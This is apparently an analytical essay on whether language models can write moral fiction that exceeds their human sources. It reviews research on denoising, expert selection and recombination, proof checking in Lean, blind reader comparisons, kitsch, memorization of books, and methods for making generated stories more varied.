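If 100 experts are each wrong 80% of the time, the right answer can still get the most votes because their wrong answers are scattered. On a typical question, about 20 experts choose the right answer, while the other 80 split their votes among many wrong ones. If there were only two possible answers, the same experts would vote for the wrong one almost every time. Moral verdicts often have only a few options, and people who get them wrong may all err in the same direction.

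Denoising therefore works only when there is an agreed right answer and people make different mistakes. Some parts of a story meet both conditions. A character who dies in chapter 3 shouldn't be alive in chapter 9, and different writers make this sort of slip in different places. But the ending of the nurse's story has no agreed right answer. Voting removes the ending in which the nurse takes the blame just as it removes a spelling mistake, because both are uncommon.

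A small calculation shows the trade-off between quality and coverage. Suppose the story has 20 scenes, an author has a 10% chance of spoiling each one, and temperature acts directly on these probabilities and on those of the three endings.

| Temperature | Stories with no spoiled scene | Stories in which the nurse takes the blame | Stories with both, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 10% | 122 |
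| 0.7 | 43% | 5% | 228 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 2% | 170 |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 0.07% | 7 |

Moderate sharpening here produces more good stories even with the rare ending. At temperature 0.7, fewer stories end with the nurse taking the blame, but a so much larger share of them are well made that the number of good ones almost doubles. At lower temperatures, quality improves little further, and the ending keeps getting rarer.

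Rarer endings do not get this benefit. If only one author in a thousand would choose an ending, any temperature below 1 reduces the number of well-made stories that contain it. The number falls from about 120 per million at temperature 1 to fewer than two per million at 0.5. A developer who chooses a temperature by average quality would therefore do the most damage to rare moral cases.

Voting also doesn't correct faults that most authors share. If most authors describe poverty through the same few clichés, the model will too. It will also reproduce a moral blind spot that most of them share, and do so more consistently than they did.

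### Calling up the right author

Selection works when different people know different things and mostly write about what they know. Suppose a former nurse and a former sailor each score 8 for stories about their own work and 4 for stories about the other's. Each would average 6 if asked for equal numbers of hospital and sea stories. If the nurse wrote 90% of the hospital stories in the corpus and the sailor wrote 90% of the sea stories, a model that imitates the corpus faithfully would average 7.6 on the same mix. It outperforms both writers at temperature 1 because, for each subject, it mostly imitates the one who knows it better.

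For two authors a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that this requires

average over prompts of (score of a − score of b) × (share of a − share of b) > 0

where an author's share is the proportion of the writing on that subject that comes from them. In other words, whoever writes more about a subject must tend to be the one who writes about it better. In the experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but with enough experts the model's answers were nearly perfect. Accuracy also rised with how strictly the experts kept to what they knew.

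This route suits fiction better than voting does, because it doesn't need a single right ending and can make the model more likely to imitate a rare kind of author. Suppose half of the authors who have the nurse take the blame would open with her childhood in a family where people took punishments for one another, but only one in twenty of the other authors would. Given that opening, the chance that she takes the blame rises from 10% to 53%. Sharpening now favours this ending, and a temperature of 0.5 would raise its share to 69%.

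But the person writing the prompt has to know what to ask for. Someone who has never imagined that the nurse might take the blame is unlikely to think of an opening that leads there. Post-training can also weaken the effect. The final OLMo model wrote in almost the same style no matter whose story it was continuing, so it made little use of the clues in an opening.

Selection makes a model's output worse when the people who write most about a subject know the least about it. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, gives conspiracy theories and pseudoscience as likely examples, and suggests that some genres of music or visual art may also be made by people who are unusually bad at them. Fiction about marginalized groups could have a similar problem. If outsiders wrote most of the stories about a community, a model given a prompt that names the community will mainly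 imitate the outsiders.

Even when selection works, it only reproduces what somebody could already do. Cunningham distinguishes outperforming the best individual overall from outperforming the best person on every question. A model that always found the right specialist would do the first, but would only match the specialist on each question. In moral fiction, selection can therefore recover a neglected perspective but can't supply one that no author had.

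### Joining what two authors know

Generalization is the formal counterpart of recombination. In the test by Abreu and colleagues, one expert might know who wrote a film, and another might know which award that writer won. Neither can say which award the film's writer won, but a model that learned from both might. To teach the model the form of such questions, the researchers included 80,000 two-step facts, each with both halves known to a single expert. They then asked it questions whose halves came from different experts.

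The model had learned almost all the individual facts but answered only 34% of these questions correctly. Simple shortcuts, such as naming the most common answer of the right type, scored 20%. Rewording the individual facts in more varied ways raised the model's score to 37%. Having the model write out the intermediate step, the name of the film's writer, raised it to over 60%.

Abreu and colleagues explain why a model might learn to join facts. It could memorize each two-step fact separately, or store the single facts and a rule for chaining them. Chaining is the simpler solution once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by enough to offset the added complexity of the rule, and they assume that training favours simple solutions. Here the 80,000 examples outnumbered the 54,500 facts, yet the model still got most of the questions wrong. So having both halves of an idea in the training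 data does not ensure that a model will combine them.

The nurse example has the same structure. One author shows what her silence does for the hospital, and another shows what her confession does. Connecting the two reveals that both choices protect the hospital from having to change its prices. The experiment suggests that a model is more likely to make this connection if it writes out what each choice leads to before writing the story.

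The experiment is only loosely comparable to fiction, because each of its questions had a correct answer and the difficulty lay in reaching it. A storyteller can combine almost anything with anything else, and the hard part is telling which combinations mean something. Generalization can take a model beyond every individual source, but it doesn't give the model a way to recognize which combinations are worth keeping.

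Cunningham describes another way a model might find something none of its sources noticed. Suppose its corpus contained many astronomical observations that followed a cycle no one had noticed. The model might answer as an astronomer would if asked where Venus will be on a certain date, but it might follow the cycle and be more accurate if asked to complete a record of where observers saw Venus on that date. Fiction could contain hidden regularities too, such as in how characters excuse themselves after a betrayal, and these might appear in a model's stories even if it could not state them. When he wrote, Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model outperforming people in this way.

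### Search with a checker

Abreu and colleagues note that their three routes do not cover skill discovery. One way to discover something is to generate many candidates and keep those that pass a test, which can work even if the average candidate is poor. The test can also guide training, as in the last stage of OLMo's post-training. Either way, the test adds outside information, so the process is no longer pure imitation.

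Mathematics has an unusually good test for proofs, because people and AI systems can write them in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a small part of Lean, the kernel, uses basic logical axioms to check that an argument has no gaps. Programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others.

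In November 2026, OpenAI said it had used AI to determine how quickly the work of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers, known as matrices, must grow with n. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts how researchers had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.371 by 2024. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. OpenAI says it proved that it is exactly 9/4. If so, doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8 under the best possible method, compared with 8 for the schoolbook method and about 4 if the exponent were 2.

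Voting would have given the wrong answer here. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues often expressed extreme confidence that the answer was 2, although he saw no strong argument for it. A model that imitated their opinions at a low temperature would have repeated 2 more reliably than they did. Selection would not have helped either, because no specialist had a proof for the model to retrieve.

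On another problem, experts had guessed the right answer but could not prove it. In 2009, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed a conjecture that would rule out one kind of large advantage for quantum computers. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved it in autumn 2026 with its own research system and an unreleased Anthropic model. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, accepted the proof before he understood it, because Lean had certified it and other experts had worked through it. He did not know how much the research system and the model had each contributed.

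The proof was new, but *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) relates each of its four main steps to earlier mathematics. Generalization and search may therefore work together, with the model combining known ideas in a great many ways and the checker showing which combinations hold.

A checker provides a reason to accept an answer regardless of how many people already believe it. It also makes rare successes usable, because generating more attempts helps only if someone can find the ones that succeed.

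Filtering generated stories for rare good ones requires a judge that hardly ever accepts a failure. Suppose one story in 1,000 contains a moral insight worth keeping, and a judge recognizes all of these but also accepts 1% of the others. From 100,000 stories, the judge will keep 100 that contain such an insight and about 1,000 that don't. Only about 9% of the kept stories will contain one, and generating more stories will not improve that percentage.

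### Why moral fiction has no agreed checker

Some parts of a story are easier to check than others. A program could look for contradictions in the timeline, or measure how closely a plot resembles those in a corpus. Such checks would ease the trade-off between quality and coverage. A developer could sample at temperature 1 and discard every story with a spoiled scene. In the earlier example, only 12% of the stories would remain, but the nurse would still take the blame in 10% of them. This works only if the checker judges the scenes without penalizing the ending.

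A story's moral content could be checked against written principles, such as a developer's constitution for its model. This check would share a limitation with Lean, which can confirm that an argument proves a given statement, but people must still decide whether that statement is the one they care about. For example, Maier points out that the checked version of the 9/4 theorem leaves out division, which the written version allows. Mathematicians can work out how much that matters, and for the exponent it matters little. Similarly, a story that passes a check against written principles may be faithful to them, but the check can't show that the principles are right. It would be least informative about moral tail cases, which common moral rules handle badly.

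Readers could serve as the checker instead. Cunningham argues that people have a great deal of tacit knowledge, which they use to make judgements but can't put into words, so they can often recognize good work they could not produce. He cites research by Stiennon and colleagues in which a model trained on people's ratings of summaries wrote summaries that raters preferred to human ones 70% of the time. The human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters wanted, which would make the comparison uneven. Still, a similar search could plausibly find stories that readers consider better than anything they could write themselves.

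But Cunningham adds that when human judgement defines success, no model can exceed it. A model can be more consistent than individual judges, or better than amateurs when experts set the standard, but it can't be right when the people who define the right answer say it is wrong. If moral insight is simply whatever a panel of readers approves of, no story can exceed the panel's judgement. But if the panel can be wrong about moral insight, its approval is only fallible evidence that a story has it.

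The choice of panel also matters, because readers who disagree about whether the nurse should report her brother will also disagree about which stories pass. A developer who follows the majority is taking a vote again, and loses minority judgements in the same way. Using several panels with different outlooks, and keeping any story that at least one of them values, would preserve more of the range but also let through every panel's mistakes.

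A proof can change the minds of experts who were confident that the exponent was 2, but a story whose moral judgement most readers reject comes with nothing comparable. It may persuade some of them over time, but their disagreement does not show whether they or the story is wrong.

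## Whether generated stories can be better than skilled writers' stories

A model can exceed its sources in quality even if its range is narrow. Since no program can reliably judge a whole story, researchers ask readers to compare human and generated texts without telling them which is which. Their choices are weak evidence of a text's moral insight but better evidence of how well it is written. The results depend on how the researchers prepared the model, who the readers are, and which writers the model is compared with.

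### Imitating fifty authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 28 writers, nearly all of them students or graduates of leading American creative writing programmes. Writers and models were asked for an excerpt of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. They received the same prompt, which included 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of what should happen in the excerpt.

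The researchers also bought the complete works of 30 living authors and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's works. Each copy learned to turn a summary of a passage into the passage. The researchers excluded from training the original passage that the writers and models were to emulate.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of excerpts with the same content, one written by a human and one generated. They chose which was better written and, with the author's original passage in front of them, which was closer to the author's style. The writers never judged their own work.

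| Generated excerpts and readers | Chose the model for quality | Odds ratio | Chose the model for style | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone, trained readers | 27% | 0.13 | 29% | 0.16 |
| Prompting alone, general readers | 57% | 1.82 | 51% | 1.06 |
| Fine-tuned, trained readers | 58% | 1.87 | 74% | 8.16 |
| Fine-tuned, general readers | 70% | 5.42 | 80% | 16.65 |

An odds ratio above 1 means readers chose the model more often than the human writer. These ratios make the preference look stronger than it is because they divide the odds of choosing the model by the odds of choosing the human writer. If readers choose the model 58% of the time, the two odds are about 1.4 and 0.7, so the ratio is about 1.9.

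Fine-tuning changed the trained readers' judgement of quality from a clear preference for the human writers to a modest preference for the model, at 58% (95% confidence interval about 52% to 63%). That figure comes from only 30 generated excerpts, each paired with three human ones. Readers preferred the model on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, but that count pools all the readers, and general readers made 21 of the 24 judgements on each pair.

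*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the trained readers' verdicts on the same pairs as majority votes. By this count, the human excerpt won 82.7% of the pairs when the model was only prompted, and the model won 62.2% after fine-tuning. The 82.7% is higher than the 73% of individual choices because a majority vote among three readers exaggerates whichever preference most of them have. Since both papers report verdicts on the same pairs, they do not independently confirm each other.

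Part of the improvement came from removing habits that trained readers disliked. An AI-detection program flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained readers were less likely to choose a prompted excerpt if it had a high detection score, and the density of clichés explained about 16% of this effect. After fine-tuning, clichés no longer made a measurable difference. This kind of training makes the model imitate one accomplished author, which is different from denoising, in which many authors' errors cancel out.

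### The author was not in the contest

The fine-tuned model beat people who were imitating an author. Chakrabarty and Dhillon say they left out the authors' own passages because readers might recognize them or find them online. This was sensible, but it means the study did not compare the model with the best of its sources, which the definition of transcendence requires. On style, no imitation can surpass the author's own passage, because that passage sets the standard.

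The writers were also imitating another author, which they don't normally do. They had 20 passages to study, while the fine-tuning data contained on average 583 times as many tokens as the prompt. A novelist who has spent years developing her own voice might be worse than the model at imitating Rushdie but still write better fiction than the model when she uses that voice.

The prompts also supplied the moral content. One called for an excerpt in the style of Ottessa Moshfegh in which the narrator repeatedly watches footage of the September 11 attacks, sees a woman who resembles her missing friend leap from the North Tower, and feels an unsettling admiration for the woman's beauty and courage. Few writers would think of that reaction, but Moshfegh had, and the prompt included it. The experiment therefore tested whether a model could put such a situation into words, not whether it could invent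 one.

A few other tests have included authors writing as themselves. The fantasy novelist Lawrence (2025) posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog, some generated and the rest written by him and three other established authors, including Robin Hobb. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, readers could not reliably tell them apart and preferred the generated ones. Lawrence expected that human authors would have won decisively with 20,000-word novellas, but he couldn't have persuaded busy authors to write them or enough people to read them.

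*The New York Times* published a similar quiz in March 2026. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite it in support of their findings because 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the generated text. According to the forum post *hot take problems with ai prose*, the human passages included one from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*. But the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) quotes the newspaper's explanation that a model chose each piece of strong human writing and then wrote its own version, so it always had a good passage to build on. The quiz also used only five pairs of passages, and the large number of readers doesn't make up for that. FlowingData's *ai or human writing passages* (2026) adds that such short extracts don't need sustained coherence, and predicts that longer ones would favour human writers for now.

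Complete stories are a better test. For *Bot or not*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had each participant read one of six stories. Three came from established literary journals and three, on similar themes, came from ChatGPT 4.0, according to The Indian Express' *AI-written stories fool readers just fine*. Readers rated the generated stories better and more absorbing. They also gave higher ratings to stories the researchers had labelled as human, whether or not the label was true. With only three stories from each source, one weak journal story could have affected the result considerably.

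There is less evidence from professional readers. *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026) reports that one professional screenwriter preferred a model's version of a script to the human original in 9 of 15 pairs. Choosing at random would favor the model in at least 9 pairs about 30% of the time.

These tests make it likely that a model can write a short piece that many general readers prefer to a skilled writer's work. They do not establish that trained readers would also prefer the model's work when the writer is free to choose the subject and length. They also provide little evidence about the models of late 2026, because several of the tests, including the main study of 50 authors, used models from 2024. Trained readers might prefer a newer model's work even without fine-tuning.

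### Why general and trained readers disagree

The split between the two groups appeared in an earlier experiment with less accomplished writers. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, asked 60 ordinary people and 60 models for stories of up to five sentences that included three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The judges rated each story's creativity from 1 to 5:

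| Judges | Human stories | Generated stories |
|---|---|---|
| Two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| 96 general readers | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Three language models | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The two students gave higher ratings to stories that differed more from the other stories written with the same three words. General readers gave such stories lower ratings, and gave higher ratings to stories with more distinct words. The model judges' ratings followed the same pattern as general readers' ratings, which is a reason for caution about studies that use a model to score fiction, including those that compared base and post-trained models.

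Some of this disagreement may come from how much each judge read rather than from taste. The two students rated all 431 stories, and the phrase "in the heart of the" turned up 33 times in the generated ones. General readers rated about 14 stories each, so they had much less chance to notice the repetition.

The students also correctly identified whether a person or a model had written a story 94% of the time, compared with 81% for general readers. If suspecting that a model wrote a story lowers its rating, as the labels did in the Villanova study, some of the low scores the students gave could reflect prejudice. Fine-tuning would remove this disadvantage as well as the clichés, so the study of 50 authors can't fully separate the two effects.

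The reasons readers gave suggest that general and trained readers were also looking for different things. In the study of 50 authors, general readers often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. One complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for them. Trained readers wrote more about the narrator's perspective and the characters' motives, and more often quoted particular lines. But after learning that they had sometimes chosen a model's text, one trained writer worried that they had been looking mainly for readability and had passed over something more unusual.

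Trained readers also agreed with one another about quality much more than general readers did. Their agreement, where 1 would be perfect, was 0.41 for prompted excerpts and 0.67 for fine-tuned ones, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 for general readers. Their judgements could still be wrong, since people from similar writing programmes may share the same tastes.

### Kitsch

In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) propose a reason why a text can please most readers and still seem hollow. They take three criteria for kitsch from the philosopher Tomas Kulka: it depicts something that reliably triggers stock emotions, people recognize the subject instantly and effortlessly, and the depiction adds little to what they already associate with it. Kitsch has to be competent as well as conventional, because a clumsy picture of a crying child would not have the intended effect.

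To test whether readers find generated stories kitschy, the researchers took ten winning entries of about 500 words from a fiction competition. GPT-4o reduced each to a one-sentence premise and wrote a new story from it. In one human story, Tom drinks on a park bench for hours and has nobody left to go back to. He remembers being drunk in a playground and screaming for Bella while other parents hurried their children away. In GPT-4o's version, Sam clutches his dead daughter's stuffed lion and finally resolves to honour her memory by trying to change.

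The 101 participants first chose one of four definitions of kitsch, then said which story in each pair was kitschier and which they enjoyed more:

| Definition chosen | Participants | Judged the generated story kitschier |
|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85.1% |
| Easy to take in | 17 | 70.6% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% |
| Niche taste | 27 | 42.2% |

The generated story was rated more enjoyable in 67% of the ratings, with no significant difference between the four groups. Among people who defined kitsch as something easy to take in, the chance of enjoying the generated story more was 80% when they judged it the kitschier of the two stories and 52% when they did not.

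This shows that readers can enjoy a story with little artistic value, so a survey that asks only about enjoyment may reward kitsch. For moral fiction, the third criterion matters most. A story about Sam may move readers by confirming what they already feel about guilt and redemption, without giving them anything new to think about. This fits the finding that generated stories tend to resolve their conflicts and explain their themes.

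Ease of reading can't be the whole explanation, though. In the experiment by Ismayilzada and colleagues, the generated stories were longer and more complex than the human ones, and general readers still rated them as more creative. The two results are compatible if people like familiar situations described in elaborate language. The questions also differed, and a reader can find a story creative without enjoying it, or enjoy it without finding it creative.

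Klinge and colleagues go further, arguing that the way developers train language models makes kitsch almost inevitable. Predicting text favours conventional wording, they say, and training on human preferences favours mass appeal. The second point is more convincing than the first, because a base model that samples faithfully from the mixture keeps unusual wording. They also find it hard to imagine training that would solve the problem, but fine-tuning on one author's books removed many of the clichés and won over trained readers. The fine-tuned model was writing excerpts whose content a human author had already supplied, so the result doesn't show whether it would use stock situations if it had to invent its own.

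### Whose sentences did readers prefer?

A fine-tuned model might also write well by repeating what it has memorized. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn summaries of passages into the passages themselves, almost the same task as in the study of 50 authors. They then gave the models summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Over many attempts, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of the text of some of these books, sometimes more than 460 words in a row. Fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's books also led to models reproducing text by more than 30 other authors.

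The models had memorized these books before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning made the text accessible again. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which were almost certainly in the models' earlier training data, had a similar effect, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories had very little.

If something similar happened in the study of 50 authors, readers may have preferred some excerpts because they contained the author's own sentences. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked for this and report no verbatim copying. They measured the word sequences shared with the original passage on a scale where identical texts score 1, and scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.23. But comparing each excerpt with only one passage could miss sentences copied from elsewhere. Liu and colleagues found that when GPT-4o copied runs of more than 20 words, about 40% of those runs came from a different part of the book than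 the one in the prompt.

But the headline figures overstate how much a single output copies. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 attempts at every passage and counted any run of at least five matching words. When they fine-tuned and tested a model on the same author, the closest match to the reader study, the attempts together recovered about 35% of a book on average. About 90% of the recovered words were in runs of five to nine words, and less than 2% were in runs of 50 or more. The reader study used one generated excerpt per author, so copying probably does not explain the whole preference. Comparing each winning excerpt with everything its author has published would settle the question better than an average score.

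In the same experiments, the share of a book that Liu and colleagues could recover rose with the book's number of ratings on the website Goodreads, with a correlation of 0.70. A model can keep much of a bestseller word for word and hardly anything of a novel that few people have read. This fits the idea that a model is a lossy copy of its sources, since a finite summary would probably lose rare items first.

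### What a literary prize would show

In 2026, readers online alleged that three of the five winning entries for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize were AI-generated. If true, this would suggest that generated stories can compete with those of skilled writers, but the allegations remain unproven. Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* reports that a detection program supported them, but a separate check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive. Detectors can also mistake human writing for AI writing and AI writing for human writing, and their accuracy on excerpts by American writing students may not carry over to writers from dozens of countries.

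Even a proven case would show only that one jury preferred one generated story to the other entries. It would not show how many drafts a person had discarded, how much they had rewritten, whether the model could do it again, or whether the story was better than the work of authors who did not enter. The verdict of a jury that didn't know a model was involved would still be useful evidence about quality, because jurors read closely and compare many stories.

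Holloway's *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings* mentions a study of more than 14,000 self-published books in which titles with signs of AI generation sold less than human-authored ones. Sales depend on marketing and reputation as well as on the writing, so these lower sales don't contradict the blind tests.

### Better stories that are more alike

Most writers who use a model ask it for something less than a finished story, such as an idea they then write up themselves. This could combine the model's strengths with their own. Doshi and Hauser tested this in 2024 by giving some writers plot ideas from a model. As *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) recounts, readers rated the resulting stories more creative than those written without AI help, but the stories were also significantly more similar to one another.

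The nurse example shows how both can happen. Suppose half of the 100 authors keep their own endings, and the other half take theirs from an assistant that has the nurse report her brother 78% of the time and take the blame 2% of the time. If the assistant also helps its users write more clearly, each of their stories may improve, but the number in which the nurse takes the blame falls from ten to about six. No single author would notice the loss, and those who use the assistant have a good reason to continue.

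The narrowing depends on writers getting ideas from much the same source. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by adding 300 plots that a model wrote in the roles of ten characters. Stories based on these plots were about as varied as stories by people who had no AI help, with some sign of greater variety when each writer received only one plot. The researchers conclude that the trade-off may come from giving everyone the same version of the tool rather than from a limit of the technology.

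## Whether prompting and recombination produce new moral situations

Giving a model ten characters to play made its plot ideas more varied, but varied plots can still pose the same moral problem. If the nurse became a vet whose sister steals antibiotics for farmers who cannot pay, the vet would face essentially the same choice. So whether a model can produce a new moral situation depends on what counts as new.

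### Facts, conflicts and judgements

Moral novelty comes in three grades. A story has new facts if only its circumstances are new, so the reasoning that settled an earlier case also settles this one. It has a new conflict if it sets considerations against each other that earlier stories did not, so readers can't simply reuse an earlier answer. It offers a new judgement or insight if it gives readers a reason to see a conflict, old or new, differently.

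Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is a plausible example of a new conflict. The creature asks his maker, Victor Frankenstein, for a companion. Victor agrees, then destroys the unfinished companion because he fears that the two would have children who threaten humanity. His duty to someone he made conflicts with his duty to everyone else, and stories about ordinary parents give little guidance on which comes first. The conflict still has a partial precedent in *Paradise Lost*, the source of the novel's epigraph, where Adam complains that he never asked God to make him.

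Ursula K. Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973) is harder to grade. The happiness of a whole city depends on the misery of one child locked in a cellar. The citizens know this, and most learn to live with it, but a few leave the city forever. These facts are new, but they pose an old conflict. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan asks his brother whether he would make humanity happy if it required torturing one child, and Le Guin's subtitle credits a similar idea to the philosopher William James. Le Guin adds a response. James and Ivan ask whether anyone would accept such a bargain, whereas the people of Omelas already benefit from it, and those who leave give up their share without freeing the child. Readers still argue about whether leaving is admirable. A story can therefore borrow its central conflict and still offer a new judgement.

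In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within existing rules, and transformational creativity changes the rules so that people can have ideas they could not have had before. These kinds describe how an idea relates to existing ways of thinking, while the grades of new facts, new conflicts and new judgements describe what a story gives its readers, so the two lists do not match item by item. Shelley created a new conflict by combining a parent's duties with the artificial creation of life, and Le Guin reached a new judgement by exploring a theme she had inherited. Even if models can only combine and explore, their stories might still offer more than new facts.

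### Telling a model to be different

The simplest ways to make generated stories less alike are to change the sampling settings or to ask for something different. D K and Hatzel tried both with their forum prompts. In one test, a group of models took turns writing, and each model received all the group's earlier stories and was instructed to write one as different as possible. Stories by the same model became less alike, but the generated stories still resembled one another much more than they resembled human stories.

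Part of the problem may be that "different" doesn't specify what should change. A model given a story about a lighthouse keeper can follow the instruction by writing about a clockmaker with the same regrets.

In D K and Hatzel's temperature tests, only the version of a small model without preference training became appreciably more varied. When an automated judge picked the closer match to one of this version's stories, it chose another story by the same version 99.2% of the time at temperature 0.2 and 76.9% at temperature 1. Even at 1, it rarely chose a human story. D K and Hatzel also tried four values of top-p, which limits each draw to the most probable tokens that together hold a share p of the probability, but found no consistent effect.

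These tests give limited evidence about sampling settings because none used a temperature above 1, which is needed to make rare tokens more likely than they are under the model's own distribution. The judge was also a small model that agreed with human annotators only 77% of the time. The result for the instruction has some independent support, though. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that when GPT-4o was repeatedly asked for stories far from its previous ones, the results were still much less varied than human stories.

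### Asking for several answers with probabilities

In verbalized sampling, the user asks a model for five stories and the probability of each, instead of just one story. The user can also ask only for unusual responses, such as those with a probability below 0.10. Zhang and colleagues proposed the method in their study of typicality bias, raters' slight preference for familiar text.

The method assumes that a model with mode collapse gives the most typical response to any request, and that what is typical depends on the request. The typical response to a request for one story is a stock story, whereas a request for several stories with their probabilities typically produces a varied set, ideally one that reflects what the model learned before post-training. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states in this way, the probabilities it wrote, averaged over ten attempts, were close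 to how often the states' names appear in a large training corpus.

In creative writing, verbalized sampling increased measured variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. People also rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
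| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The improvement for stories was the smallest of the three, but nearly all of it came from asking for probabilities. For jokes, asking for a list was enough. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) similarly found that, for simple questions with many correct answers, verbalized sampling was no better than asking for all the answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request reached 93% coverage and verbalized sampling 87%. The benefit of asking for probabilities therefore seems to depend on the task.

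In the published examples, the novelty that verbalized sampling adds is in the facts of the story. Asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", a model wrote three times about a woman called Elara who vanishes, leaving Liam with a cold, empty bed. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about a friend who announces by email that he is moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and an old DJ who collapses behind his turntables. The second set is much more varied, but all the openings are about sudden loss, and none presents a moral conflict.

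In a test closer to moral choice, models simulated conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to a children's charity. With verbalized sampling, the distribution of donations was closer to that of real participants, and the simulated donors sometimes resisted or changed their minds. The method can therefore restore variety in what characters decide, as well as in their names and where they live.

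For the nurse's story, this would mostly mean better coverage. Suppose post-training has cut the share of stories in which she takes the blame from 10% to 2%. A hundred separate requests would produce about two of them. If the model listed all three endings with the authors' original probabilities, a program that drew from the list a hundred times at those probabilities would produce about ten. That would be a real gain for a rare moral case, but some author would still have written each ending before.

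### Rewarding variety in training

Developers can also train a model to write more varied stories. In preference training, Chung and colleagues weighted each pair of stories by the preferred story's deviation, its average distance from the other stories written for the same prompt.

Suppose the distance between two of the 100 nurse stories is 0 if their endings match and 1 if they don't. The deviation is then about 0.40 for a story in which the nurse reports her brother, 0.71 if she keeps quiet and 0.91 if she takes the blame. Chung and colleagues subtract the smallest deviation from each and scale the results to average 1, which gives weights of 0, 2.1 and 3.6. In this simplified case, the model would learn nothing from pairs in which the preferred story has the most common ending.

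However, the weight depends only on the preferred story. Chung and colleagues used votes on a Reddit writing forum to decide which story was better. If readers always voted for other endings over the one in which the nurse takes the blame, that ending would never be the preferred story, and its high weight would have no effect. The method helps rare stories that readers like, but not judgements that most readers reject.

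With this method, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters produced stories almost as varied as the human ones, with little loss in predicted votes. Five of the paper's authors compared sets of four stories blind, reading summaries instead of the full stories. They always found the Llama model's sets more varied than GPT-4o's. Compared with sets from the same Llama model given ordinary preference training, they found the new method's sets more varied 62% of the time and less varied 26% of the time, but they agreed with one another only slightly in this second comparison.

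One of the prompts was "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." All four of GPT-4o's stories were about a new leader who doubts himself. The retrained model wrote about a president who cannot bring himself to take a life, a couple with dark secrets who shelter from a storm, a child who discovers that her family hunts sea spirits, and a bear prince who faces an arranged marriage. The president's story has the clearest moral conflict, but the conflict between the demands of office and conscience is very old.

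More recent training methods specify what should vary. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, rewarded a model for spreading a batch of stories evenly over nine genres, three styles and three tones, and for using different names in each story. Stories that failed a quality check received no reward for variety. On average, the method scored more than 9% higher on measures of diversity than the alternatives. But a model could receive the full reward while repeating the same moral situation, such as the nurse reporting her brother, in different genres and with different names.

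*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) trained models to insert a special marker that makes the text after it more like a base model's. Annotators rated the results as more creative than ordinary post-trained output in 70.3% of cases. Because they were judging creativity in general, their ratings do not show whether the choices facing the characters had changed.

There is evidence that such methods can miss deeper patterns. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that stories became less varied in how their emotions rise and fall and in what kind of opening they have, even with training designed to preserve diversity. The usual measures of wording and meaning did not detect the change. If they can miss a loss of variety in something as broad as a story's emotional shape, they can also miss one in its moral conflicts.

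### Building dilemmas from parts

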